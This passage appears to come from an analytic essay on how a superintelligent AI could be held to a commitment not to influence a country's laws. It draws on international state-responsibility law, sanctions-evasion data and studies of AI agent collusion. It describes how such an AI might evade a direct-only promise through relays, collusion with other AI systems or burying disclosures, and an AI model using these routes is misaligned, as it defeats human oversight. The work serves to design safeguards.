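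The judges also examined a training manual that the CIA had written for the contras in 1983. It advised them to "neutralize" judges and officials after something resembling a trial, and to hire professional criminals for certain jobs. The CIA said it had meant to moderate the contras' behaviour. By fourteen votes to one, the Court found that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law, though it didn't attribute any resulting crimes to the United States. The Court considered whether such crimes were likely or foreseeable when the CIA supplied the manual. The people responsible for supplying it had known of allegations that the contras were already committing such crimes. S would find it hard to plead ignorance under a similar test, because it could foresee so much of what K would do with its advice.

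### How much control is enough

In 1999 another court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, objected that the test of effective control let states escape responsibility too easily. It was hearing the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of crimes committed during the war in Bosnia, and had to decide whether the war was international. That depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia.

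The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), a volume of rulings and commentary, reproduces the tribunal's reasoning. A state that hires one person for one job should answer for what it told that person to do. An organised group carries out a series of activities, so a state with "overall control" of the group should answer for all of them. Overall control requires more than giving the group money and equipment. The state must also help plan and supervise the group's operations, but it need not have ordered each crime. The tribunal warned that states could otherwise use the lack of specific instructions to avoid responsibility.

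The International Court of Justice responded in 2007, in its judgment on Bosnia's case against Serbia, which covered the genocide at Srebrenica. It said overall control might well be a suitable test of whether a war is international, the only question the tribunal had needed to decide. But a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the Court held that using overall control to decide responsibility stretched the link between a state and the wrongdoers "almost to breaking point". The Court kept to effective control and required proof of it for each operation in which violations took place. It found no such proof and did not attribute the massacres to Serbia.

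| Test | What H would have to prove | What S would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | The group has no real autonomy from S | Everything the group does |
| Overall control | S supports the group and helps to plan and supervise its work | The group's activities, including those S never ordered |
| Effective control | S gave the instructions for a particular operation, or controlled it | That operation |

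Suppose S's foundation pays a farmers' league in H, helps write its yearly programme and reviews its progress every month. At a rally, the league's organisers threaten a member of parliament. Under overall control, the threat is S's act even if S didn't know about it beforehand. Under effective control, it is S's act only if S ordered the threat or was running the rally.

Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many separate acts, so the Court should judge Serbia's control over the whole campaign instead of each operation. The Court answered that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless there is a clearly expressed special rule. That exception means S and H could write their own test into the promise.

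The Court still found that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent the genocide, which applies even if the killers are not its agents. In the earlier Corfu Channel case, Albania was responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in Albanian waters, although, according to the United Nations volume, a third state had laid them. H could similarly ask S to promise to warn it whenever S has reason to think that its work for K is about to affect H's laws. A duty to warn would apply even to effects that S never wanted, as long as S knew about them.

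### Instructions, help, direction and coercion

The Commission's Articles on State Responsibility treat private third parties differently from states. Article 8 covers private persons and groups, so it suits F. A state is responsible for what such persons or groups do on its instructions, under its direction, or under its control, and any one of the three is enough.

If S tells F's lobbyists to press for the land law, S itself has legally lobbied parliament and has broken even a commitment that covers only direct influence. But if S only convinces F that the land law would be good for business, the lobbying remains F's own. The deletion test from computer security was more lenient, because it treated F as a separate party even when S had told it what to do.

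Buying the firm wouldn't change this by itself. The International Law Commission notes that international law generally treats a company as separate from its owner. In one case, a tribunal refused to attribute a state-owned Iranian oil company's seizure of property to Iran without proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Where a state had used its ownership to achieve a particular result, tribunals attributed the company's conduct to the state. H would therefore need evidence that the owner directed F's conduct, such as minutes of F's board meetings, more than proof of who owns F.

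Vague instructions also give S some protection from responsibility. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to private persons doesn't normally take on the risk that they will carry out the instructions unlawfully. If they do, the state's responsibility depends on whether their conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If S asked F to improve farmers' access to credit and F decided to bribe a member of parliament, S would probably not be responsible for the bribe unless it had effective control of what F was doing.

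K is a state, so Article 8 doesn't apply to it. If it did, H would have to show that S had instructed K to make the demand or had controlled K in making it, and ten years of good advice would not be enough. Three other articles cover a state's responsibility for what another state does.

Article 16 covers a state that helps another commit a wrongful act. Suppose S drafts K's demand and supplies maps of the farmland that K's companies want. S is responsible only if it knows the circumstances that make K's act wrongful and the act would also be wrongful if S did it. The article mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that S must have meant to help K commit the act, which makes H's case harder. S's help must also have contributed significantly to the act, though it need not have been essential, and S would be responsible only for its own contribution.

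States have argued about this kind of help for decades. Moynihan (2016) gives the example of countries outside the coalition that let its forces use their airspace or territory for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1986 Britain let American planes take off from its bases to bomb Libya, and Libya held it partly responsible. Britain had clearly helped, but it answered that the raid was lawful self-defence, so it had not assisted a wrongful act. S could likewise argue that K's demand is lawful, and its case would be stronger, because a state may usually offer its neighbour a trade deal on whatever terms it likes.

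Article 16 mentions only help to other states, so it is unclear whether it covers F and A. Just Security, a law and policy site, analysed the parallel case of organised armed groups and concluded that a state runs a high legal risk if it assists their wrongful conduct. But lobbying firms are very different from armed groups, and most of what these firms do is legal.

Article 17 makes a state responsible for the whole of another state's wrongful act if it both directed and controlled that act. The commentary in the United Nations volume defines both terms narrowly. "Controls" means domination over the act, not oversight and still less "mere influence or concern". "Directs" means giving operational directions, not making suggestions. In February 1944, during the German occupation of Rome, Italian police forced their way into the Basilica of St Paul. The Vatican protested and held the Germans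 responsible because the police were working under their control. S would need similar control over K's foreign ministry to meet this test.

Unused power over another state isn't enough to make a state responsible for what the other does. Before the Boer War, Britain had formal supremacy over the South African Republic, but a tribunal later declined to hold Britain responsible for a wrong the Republic had done to an American named Brown. It found that Britain's authority fell far short of what responsibility would require, and that Britain had never tried to interfere in the Republic's internal administration. Pettit's view of freedom is the opposite, since it treats a capacity to interfere as objectionable even if nobody uses it. But if S did direct and control the demand, S would be responsible for it however much K's ministers liked the idea.

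Article 18 covers coercion, in which one state forces another to act. The pressure must leave the coerced state "no effective choice", so making refusal painful isn't enough. If S threatened to stop reworking K's budget, K would face an awful year, but it could still refuse. Most pressure that sways governments therefore doesn't meet this test.

Whether these articles apply also depends on who has promised what. Articles 16 and 17 apply only if the act is wrongful for K and would also be wrongful if S did it. Article 18 requires only that the act would have been wrongful for K if nobody had forced K to do it. The table shows whether S would be responsible to H under each article, assuming the only possible wrong is breaking a promise not to press for the law.

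| Who promised H not to press for the law? | S helps K | S directs and controls K | S coerces K |
|---|---|---|---|
| S only | no | no | no |
| K only | no | no | yes |
| Both | yes, for S's share | yes | yes |
| Neither | no | no | no |

The running example belongs in the top row. S has made a promise and K hasn't, so S could help, direct or even force K to make the demand without incurring responsibility under any of the three articles. The commentary includes the principle that "a state cannot do by another what it cannot do by itself", but applies it to obligations that bind both states. If S's promise doesn't mention third parties, the general law won't extend it to what S does through them.

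Bribery is one exception. The International Law Commission says in a footnote that a state that bribes another state's official to perform an official act would be responsible under Article 8 or Article 17. S would therefore take a greater legal risk by paying K's trade minister than by paying K's treasury, though paying the treasury might change K's policy just as much.

### Promises that name indirect acts

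Persuasion is S's most likely method, but the general rules cover little of it. According to the commentary in the United Nations volume, inciting another state to do wrong does not usually make the inciter responsible, unless the inciter also gives concrete support or directs and controls the act. The commentary adds that particular treaties can forbid incitement, as the Genocide Convention does.

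Article I of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty goes further still. It bans indirect transfers, and it bans encouraging or inducing other states to make nuclear weapons as well as assisting them. It also avoids the problem with the top row of the table, because the promise is about what the helper does, whether or not the recipient's act is wrongful. A country that never joined the treaty doesn't break it by building a bomb, but a nuclear power that helped would still break its own promise.

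A promise to H on the same pattern might say that S will not seek changes to H's land law, directly or indirectly, and will not assist, encourage or induce anybody else to seek them. S would break it by persuading K, even if K was free to make the demand and made it for good reasons of its own. But "induce" suggests a purpose, so S's lawyers would argue that the word doesn't cover advice on food prices that happened to set K thinking about farmland.

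Article 15 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001) recognises breaches that consist of "a series of actions or omissions defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs with the act that completes the series, and then extends back to the first. This rule would suit the case in which S keeps choosing, among options equally good for K, the one that favours the land law. No single choice is objectionable, but the promise could forbid a consistent pattern of them. If it forbade ten such choices in a row, the tenth would complete the breach, which would date from the first. The promise has to define the series as a wrong, because a series of innocent acts is not otherwise a breach.

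H can get all these undertakings from S without asking K, because they restrict only what S does, but H cannot bind K that way. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted in the United Nations volume, a treaty can neither bind an outside state nor give it rights unless that state agrees. Article 35 requires the outside state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. K may therefore keep asking S for advice about H without wronging H, though S would breach its undertakings by answering.

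H would still benefit from getting K's signature. If K promised not to press for the law at anybody else's urging, the two of them would move to the third row of the table, and H could hold S responsible for helping or directing a breach by K. The non-proliferation treaty binds both sides in this way, since in Article II the states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive them. K would presumably want something in return for giving up a chance to use the best available adviser on a matter it cares about.

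A treaty can give a right to a state that hasn't joined it more easily than it can impose a duty on that state. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, the state is presumed to agree to the right unless it indicates otherwise. The countries where S's computers are located could agree among themselves that no AI system on their territory may seek to change H's laws through others. If they meant to give H a right to this protection, H would have it without having taken part in the negotiations. This could help a small country that wasn't invited to them.

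### Where the comparison breaks down

S is not a state, and the International Law Commission's articles cover only the responsibility of states. If a private company in some country runs S, S's conduct is private, and that country is responsible for it only if it instructed, directed or controlled S. H would have to prove that a government had effective control of a superintelligence, so H's claim is weaker when people have less control over S. H may also lack standing, since only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice and a human domain need not be a state.

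The Court also needs the consent of the states whose conduct it judges. It will not rule on whether S helped K to do wrong if it would first have to rule on K's conduct in K's absence. Lawyers call this the *Monetary Gold* principle, after a case about gold removed from Rome in 1943. A promise about S's own behaviour avoids much of this difficulty, since judging it may not require a finding that K acted unlawfully. But someone would have to set up a court with power over S, and S would have to keep accepting its authority. The United States, by contrast, stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case seventeen months before it lost.

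Evidence against S would also be hard to get. Nicaragua could prove American support largely because Americans had discussed it in public. Congress debated and passed laws on funding the contras, officials defended the policy, and a former CIA analyst testified for Nicaragua. Even so, the International Court of Justice found too little evidence that the United States had controlled the contras' operations. S has no parliament that votes on its plans and perhaps no colleagues who might resign and talk. The control test was hard to meet even against an open democracy, and it could be close to impossible to meet against S unless the promise also obliged S to keep records and show them to H.

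Non-intervention rests on the idea that states are equal in law, however unequal they are in strength. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court rejected a supposed right to intervene partly because, in practice, only the most powerful states could use it. An injured state may enforce the rule itself through *countermeasures*, suspending some of its obligations to the wrongdoer until the wrongdoer complies. H could stop buying S's services or close the gateway, but it might suffer more from that than S would. Nicaragua was also far weaker than the United States, but the United States had allies, voters and a reputation to consider, and S might have nothing comparable at stake.

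Consent may be the weakest point. Under Article 20, valid consent makes an act lawful within the limits of that consent. The Court said that an opposition group's request cannot justify intervention, since any state could then intervene whenever it found a friendly opposition, but it accepted that a government's request can. This works fairly well between states, because a foreign power that wants an invitation usually has to bribe or threaten someone to get it, and both leave evidence. S might only have to make a good case to H's cabinet. The ministers could then release S from its promise by a lawful vote, before K had even approached them.

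## Must a commitment cover third parties to mean anything?

S needs a release from H's ministers only if its commitment prevents it from getting what it wants. A commitment that covers only direct influence may never do that, because K can deliver the demand instead. But a commitment that covered every third party might leave S unable to do anything, so H needs wording that avoids both problems.

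### The argument from cheap detours

The case that a direct-only commitment is worthless has three premises:

1. S can get what it wants in H by acting through others.
2. Acting through others costs S little more than contacting H directly.
3. S will take the detour whenever it gains by it.

If all three are true, the commitment changes S's route and almost nothing else.

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much depends on the price of the detour. Let v be the value to S of some change in H, D the cost of bringing it about directly, and R the cost of the cheapest relay. Without a promise, S goes ahead if v is greater than D or R, whichever is lower. Under a direct-only commitment, S goes ahead if v is greater than R. The commitment therefore prevents only those changes for which

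D < v < R.

Suppose S would like to make 100 changes in H, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and making each one by direct contact takes effort equal to 10 on the same scale. Without a commitment, S makes the 90 changes worth more than 10. If S commits to avoiding direct contact and the easiest relay takes 12 per change, the commitment stops two of them. If the relay takes 40, the commitment stops 30, and if it takes 10 or less, the commitment stops none.

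Third parties can increase the amount S spends per successful change by refusing some requests. If K agrees only half the time and S has to spend the 12 either way, S will approach K only about changes worth more than 24, so the commitment stops 14 changes. But S can go on to F and A when K refuses. If each of the three agrees half the time, independently of the others, at least one agrees in seven cases out of eight.

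### Detours around sanctions

The sanctions on Russia give some idea of what detours cost in practice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union and its allies banned many direct exports to Russia, but goods could still get there through other countries. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, looked for detours in monthly export figures from 2017 to 2023. New routes appeared within two to four months. European exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, rose by an extra 20–45% compared with other goods. Around half of the abnormal exports to these countries never arrived, and apparently disappeared while crossing Russia. Slides on this research from the EBRD, a development bank, describe the method as "simple, inexpensive".

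Yet trade rerouted through these three countries replaced only about a tenth of the lost direct exports to Russia. A detour can be cheap for each shipment and still carry little trade, because many third parties don't want to take part. Chupilkin and colleagues found less of this trade in products that usually need bank finance. It also shrank after the EU restricted transit through Russia and intermediaries faced a growing threat of penalties.

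Russia's overall supply also fell. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of its imports of 50 types of war-critical goods had fallen by more than half. About three quarters of the remaining imports came from China, and in 2025 Russia paid China roughly 300% more than China's other customers did. Across all suppliers, the premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. These premiums are an imperfect measure of what a detour costs, since many of the Chinese goods were substitutes for Western goods rather than rerouted Western goods, and Russia already paid China extra before the war. Price changes over time are clearer evidence. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) reports a Bank of Finland finding that China's prices for export-controlled goods rose 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024,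 and 9% for other buyers. *From sanctions to price surges*, a paper from the same bank's research institute, found increases even in countries that had imposed no sanctions.

A ban on direct dealings can therefore achieve something even when detours exist. But S would find detours easier than Russia's suppliers did, because advice doesn't pass through customs. The governments whose goods were leaking also wanted to stop the leaks, whereas S would be looking for a way around the ban. An army needs a steady supply of chips, so a route that delivers only a tenth of them leaves it short. But the land law has to pass only once, and if S had an independent one-in-ten chance with each of ten neighbours, it would succeed with at least one of them about 65% of the time.

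### Would other AI systems go along?

A human government might refuse S out of pride or suspicion, but it is less clear that another AI system would. If AI systems tend to side with one another, A is already available to relay S's influence to H, and H cannot safely use A to watch S.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can readily prevent collusion among superintelligent systems that answer questions. Collusion is harder when there are many different systems with conflicting goals, when they have few channels between them and can't see what the others do, and when each makes only one move instead of dealing with the others repeatedly. It is also fragile if a single defector can ruin it. Drexler thinks good engineering favours these conditions anyway, since anyone who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems and have others criticise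 the results.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these conditions in a simulated market. Agents, most of them built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, repeatedly set prices for competing products. They had no instructions to collude and no information about how demand worked. The researchers measured how far prices rose above the level ordinary competition would produce.

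| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Most of this supports Drexler. Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as did adding a fourth and fifth seller, though adding a third raised prices. The result for models of different sizes is worrying for H, because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. The difference in ability gave each a role. S and A would differ in ability much more than those two models did, and A might follow S's lead on the land law without any agreement.

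Replacing A with another system might not help H. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that when one of two colluding agents was replaced by an agent built on a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs as long as it was still profitable.

Critics of Drexler's approach doubt that any such design would work on superintelligences. Even if a designer rewards each system for informing on the others, all of them do better if none informs, and they may be able to predict one another well enough to rely on that. Humans could not predict them equally well, so they would be excluded from the agreement. Drexler responds by proposing systems that handle one problem at a time, with no memory of earlier ones and little knowledge of their wider circumstances, which would give them much less basis for an agreement.

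That answer applies to systems that somebody has designed to work together. S and A would meet in the open, talk freely and deal with each other for years, and these are nearly all the conditions that help collusion. H can create better conditions only inside its own institutions. For example, G could give S's reports to several unrelated models, each working alone, and investigate if any of them objected.

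Drexler's point about defectors also suggests that S's weakness is secrecy. S needs only one willing relay to get the land law passed, even if nine others refuse, but its part stays secret only if everyone who knows about it stays silent, including those who refused. H would therefore do better to reward informers than to hope that every third party turns S down.

### What a direct-only commitment still prevents

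Some changes are hard to bring about through a third party. S could talk privately with every voter in H each evening, remember every conversation and adjust its arguments to each person. K's ambassador and F's lobbyists couldn't do that. R is very high for this kind of influence, so a direct-only commitment prevents a great deal. The protection lasts until another AI system has similar abilities and is willing to use them on S's behalf.

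Relayed influence also reaches H through parties it has some experience of handling. H can expel K's ambassador, fine F or ban A, but it has no comparable way to punish S. This advantage shrinks if H blames the relay and doesn't trace the influence back to S, but H is still better off facing a pushy neighbour than a superintelligence.

The premise that S will take any profitable detour is also questionable. A person who promises not to read a friend's diary doesn't normally ask somebody else to read it aloud. If S understood promises in the same way, a direct-only commitment would protect H from K's demand too. But the protection would then come from S's understanding, and H would lose nothing by writing that understanding into the commitment.

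So a direct-only commitment has some value, but it does very little about the land law, because neighbours and lobbyists press for laws all the time.

### The argument from overbreadth

An end-to-end commitment would rule out influence relayed through third parties, but it would also rule out nearly everything else. Philosophers have a parallel problem with rules against harming people. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out that a drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which child they have. The drive is then partly responsible for everything that child later does, including any fatal accident. The drive will also prevent some accidents, but on many common views of morality, reasons against doing harm outweigh reasons to do good, so the lives saved do not make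 up for the lives lost. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anybody who holds such a view should try to do as little as possible. Moving to a bomb shelter in Utah wouldn't help, because buying provisions and travelling there would have the same kinds of effects.

They regard this conclusion as absurd and use it as an objection to those views. An end-to-end commitment faces a stronger version of this objection because it forbids every effect on H, good or bad. If S improves a wheat forecast on another continent, the price of bread in H may change and parliament may debate it, so S could keep such a commitment only by doing nothing for anybody.

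One repair is to count only effects that S could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen show that a fixed probability threshold is the wrong way to decide which effects count. Suppose we may ignore any outcome less likely than some threshold, and pressing a button has a chance just below it of killing one person. If we then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, we clearly ought to reconsider pressing it. S should therefore consider both how likely an effect is and how serious it would be. It would then worry about a 2% chance of changing H's land law but ignore a 50% chance of changing a customs form.

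Another repair would excuse S whenever K acted freely. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this excuse too. They imagine an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictatorship, knowing that it will use them against civilians and that a competitor will make the sale if the trader doesn't. Most people think the trader should refuse, although the killing would be the dictator's choice and would happen anyway. This suggests that S can be answerable for what K freely does. But the trader knows what the buyer intends, so the example doesn't show that S should answer for every distant effect of a wheat forecast.

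An end-to-end commitment also burdens people who never agreed to it. K's farmers would lose their forecasts to keep S's influence out of H's parliament, although K promised H nothing. People in H would lose out too. If a law student in H finds one of S's arguments in a newspaper from K and likes it, her reading counts as an intrusion under the commitment. Part of governing a country is deciding which foreign ideas to take up, and H can't do that if none are allowed in.

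Narrowing the commitment's subject makes these drawbacks much smaller. The commitment could protect a short list of decisions, such as who may own land, and leave everything else open. S could then give K forecasts as long as they didn't affect anything on the list. The student could ask for S's arguments through G. Having to wait for them would be a drawback, but a much smaller one than never seeing them.

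Another objection to an end-to-end commitment is that nobody could verify it. H would need to know how K would have behaved without S, which experiments generally cannot establish. Worse, if S broke the promise every day in trivial ways, H would learn nothing from hearing of another breach. But H can't fully verify a direct-only commitment either, since S could write to parliament from a farmer's account. A party that keeps its word may still follow a clause that nobody can check, and the wording matters only for such a party. The commitment should leave out clauses that S cannot help breaking, so that each breach H discovers is worth investigating.

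### A line that everybody can see

Another advantage of drawing the line at direct contact is that people can recognise it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher who helped to write the proposal for AI rights, applies the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a *focal point*, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. For example, players who win a prize if they all name the same positive number tend to choose 1. Schelling thought that limits in war work in a similar way. An army can stop at the shore of an island because everybody would notice a landing. A line halfway across the island would be much less stable, because an army could always advance a little further.

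Goldstein describes a game in which two sides choose between limited and total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore choose limited war only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. A conspicuous line makes it easier for each side to expect that.

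"S never contacts anybody in H" sets a clear boundary, while "S never influences H too much" sets an arbitrary one. This is a strong reason not to rely on vague limits, but it doesn't favor the direct-only commitment over every alternative. "Everything S has to say about land comes through G" would be nearly as easy to remember, and a document from S that turned up anywhere else would be an obvious breach. However, influence that K passed on in its own words would not be obvious, so only some breaches of this promise would be easy to see.

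Schelling also thought it mattered whether each side could answer a breach in kind. H can't respond in kind if S lobbies its parliament, because S has no parliament. Goldstein considers ways to create this symmetry, such as giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. Another idea, from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish "price lists" that state in advance the penalty for each hostile act. For example, a list could pair each human city with a particular computing cluster. H could publish a milder list, under which S would lose a month's business in the country for sending a letter to a member of parliament.

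Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human power. He says that strategic models of conflict stop being useful when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on ant-hills. A clear line might not hold back a superintelligence the way it holds back an army, but it could still help humans act together, since K and H's other neighbours would have to agree that S had crossed the line before they could respond.

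### Six compromises

Between the direct-only and end-to-end commitments lie several kinds of promise that cover third parties without covering every effect they pass on:

- **Named gateways.** S's influence on the protected decisions may arrive only through G.
- **A ban on using third parties as means.** S may not act on anybody else in order to change H's land law.
- **A cap.** S may influence H by any route, but only up to an agreed amount.
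- **A duty to disclose.** S must tell H what it has done that bears on the land law, through whom and why.
- **A duty of care.** S must look for serious effects on H that it could easily predict, and then avoid them or warn H.
- **Parallel promises.** K, F and A's developers promise not to carry S's influence into H.

The table applies them to four cases. In the first, S pays K to demand the land law. In the second, F sells popular loan software, made by S, that leads farmers to want the law, although S never intended this. In the third, A's developers train A on answers that S wrote for its own users, and A then recommends the law. In the fourth, parliament asks S for advice through G.

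| | K takes S's money | F sells a popular product | A learns from S's output | H asks through G | What H must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named gateways | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | H would have decided differently without S |
| Ban on using others as means | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed if S answers honestly | What S was trying to achieve |
| Cap | forbidden above the limit | forbidden above the limit | forbidden above the limit | forbidden above the limit | How much influence S had in total |
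| Duty to disclose | allowed if S reports it | allowed if S reports what it knows | allowed if S reports what it knows | allowed | S left something out |
| Duty of care | forbidden | S must check and warn | S must check if it could easily foresee this | allowed if S takes care | What S could have foreseen, and what it did |
| Parallel promises | K must refuse | F must check the product | A's developers must test for it | allowed | What the third party knew and did |

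Named gateways give H the widest protection that still lets it ask for advice. Much of the overbreadth problem remains, because F's software counts as a breach even though nobody at F or S had thought about the law. Protecting only a short list of decisions makes this more tolerable. The promise doesn't protect H if S has won over G's officials, and a breach is hard to prove because H has to show what would have happened without S.

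The ban on using others as means fits the bribe best. It leaves K free to buy advice and F free to sell software. As in the Nicaragua ruling, S answers for its own dealings with K, so H need not prove that K's demand was really S's act. But the ban doesn't cover effects that S didn't intend, however large, and H would need evidence of S's purpose, such as complete records of its reasoning that S had no chance to edit. A test of S's training would also help, because S would have less reason to use K if its developers had given it an objective under which it gained nothing from changes in H's laws.

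A cap on influence is the weakest of the six compromises, though it does allow the small effects that make an end-to-end commitment impossible. H might let S change the land law's chance of passing by no more than five percentage points a year, but nobody can measure influence on a parliament that precisely. A cap would also rule out influence that H welcomes. If S reported through G that foreign buyers were about to drain the country's wells, the news might change the law's chance of passing by 60 points, and H would want it to. Exempting G would solve that problem, but ten AI systems, each within its own limit, could still together change the law's chance of passing by 50 points in a year.

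A promise to disclose restricts S less and is easier to check. One undisclosed payment to K proves a breach, so H needn't work out whether the payment changed anything, and a single informer in K's treasury could supply the evidence. But S could keep the promise by announcing the bribe and paying it anyway, so disclosure works only if voters or officials react. S could also hide the payment among 40,000 truthful reports a day. H should require S to rank its reports by their likely effect on the protected decisions, and count a misleading ranking as a breach. Disclosure helps least with A, since S may not know who has trained a model on its answers.

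The duty of care covers F's software, which the ban on using others as means does not. To apply the duty, H could score each effect by multiplying its probability by its importance. If a customs form counts as 1 and the land law as 1,000, a 50% chance of changing the form scores 0.5, while a 2% chance of changing the law scores 20. With a limit of 10, S would have to warn H about the law but could ignore the form. To prove a breach, H could give a weaker AI system the information S had at the time. If the weaker system predicted that the loan software would lead farmers to want the land law, S could hardly claim the effect was unforeseeable. This method would miss effects that only S could foresee, which could include some of the most important ones.

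Trade law offers a working model of parallel promises. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) explains a rule that requires EU exporters of certain sensitive goods to put a promise in their contracts with most foreign buyers. In the Commission's template, the buyer agrees not to send the goods to Russia "directly or indirectly", to use its best efforts to stop later buyers from doing so, and to set up a system to detect any that do. The buyer must report problems immediately and provide compliance information within two weeks of a request. If the buyer breaks these terms, the exporter can end the contract and collect a penalty. The exporter must also tell the authorities about any breach it learns of.

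S could put a similar clause into its contracts. Customers would promise not to use its work to seek changes to H's land law, and to require the same of anyone they passed the work to. H then wouldn't have to negotiate with each customer separately. But K's government would probably insist on an exemption like the one the EU has given contracts with foreign public authorities since June 2024. A's developers might have no contract with S if they had only collected its published answers. H could still require them to test A for such leanings before selling it in the country.

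The EU clause also depends on the exporter, or some authority behind it, wanting the buyer to obey. If S wanted the land law, it could include the clause in every contract and never ask a customer for records. H would need the right to demand those records and collect the penalties itself. Even then, the clause would constrain only S's customers. S could still persuade someone who had signed nothing, so H would also need a ban on S using third parties as means.
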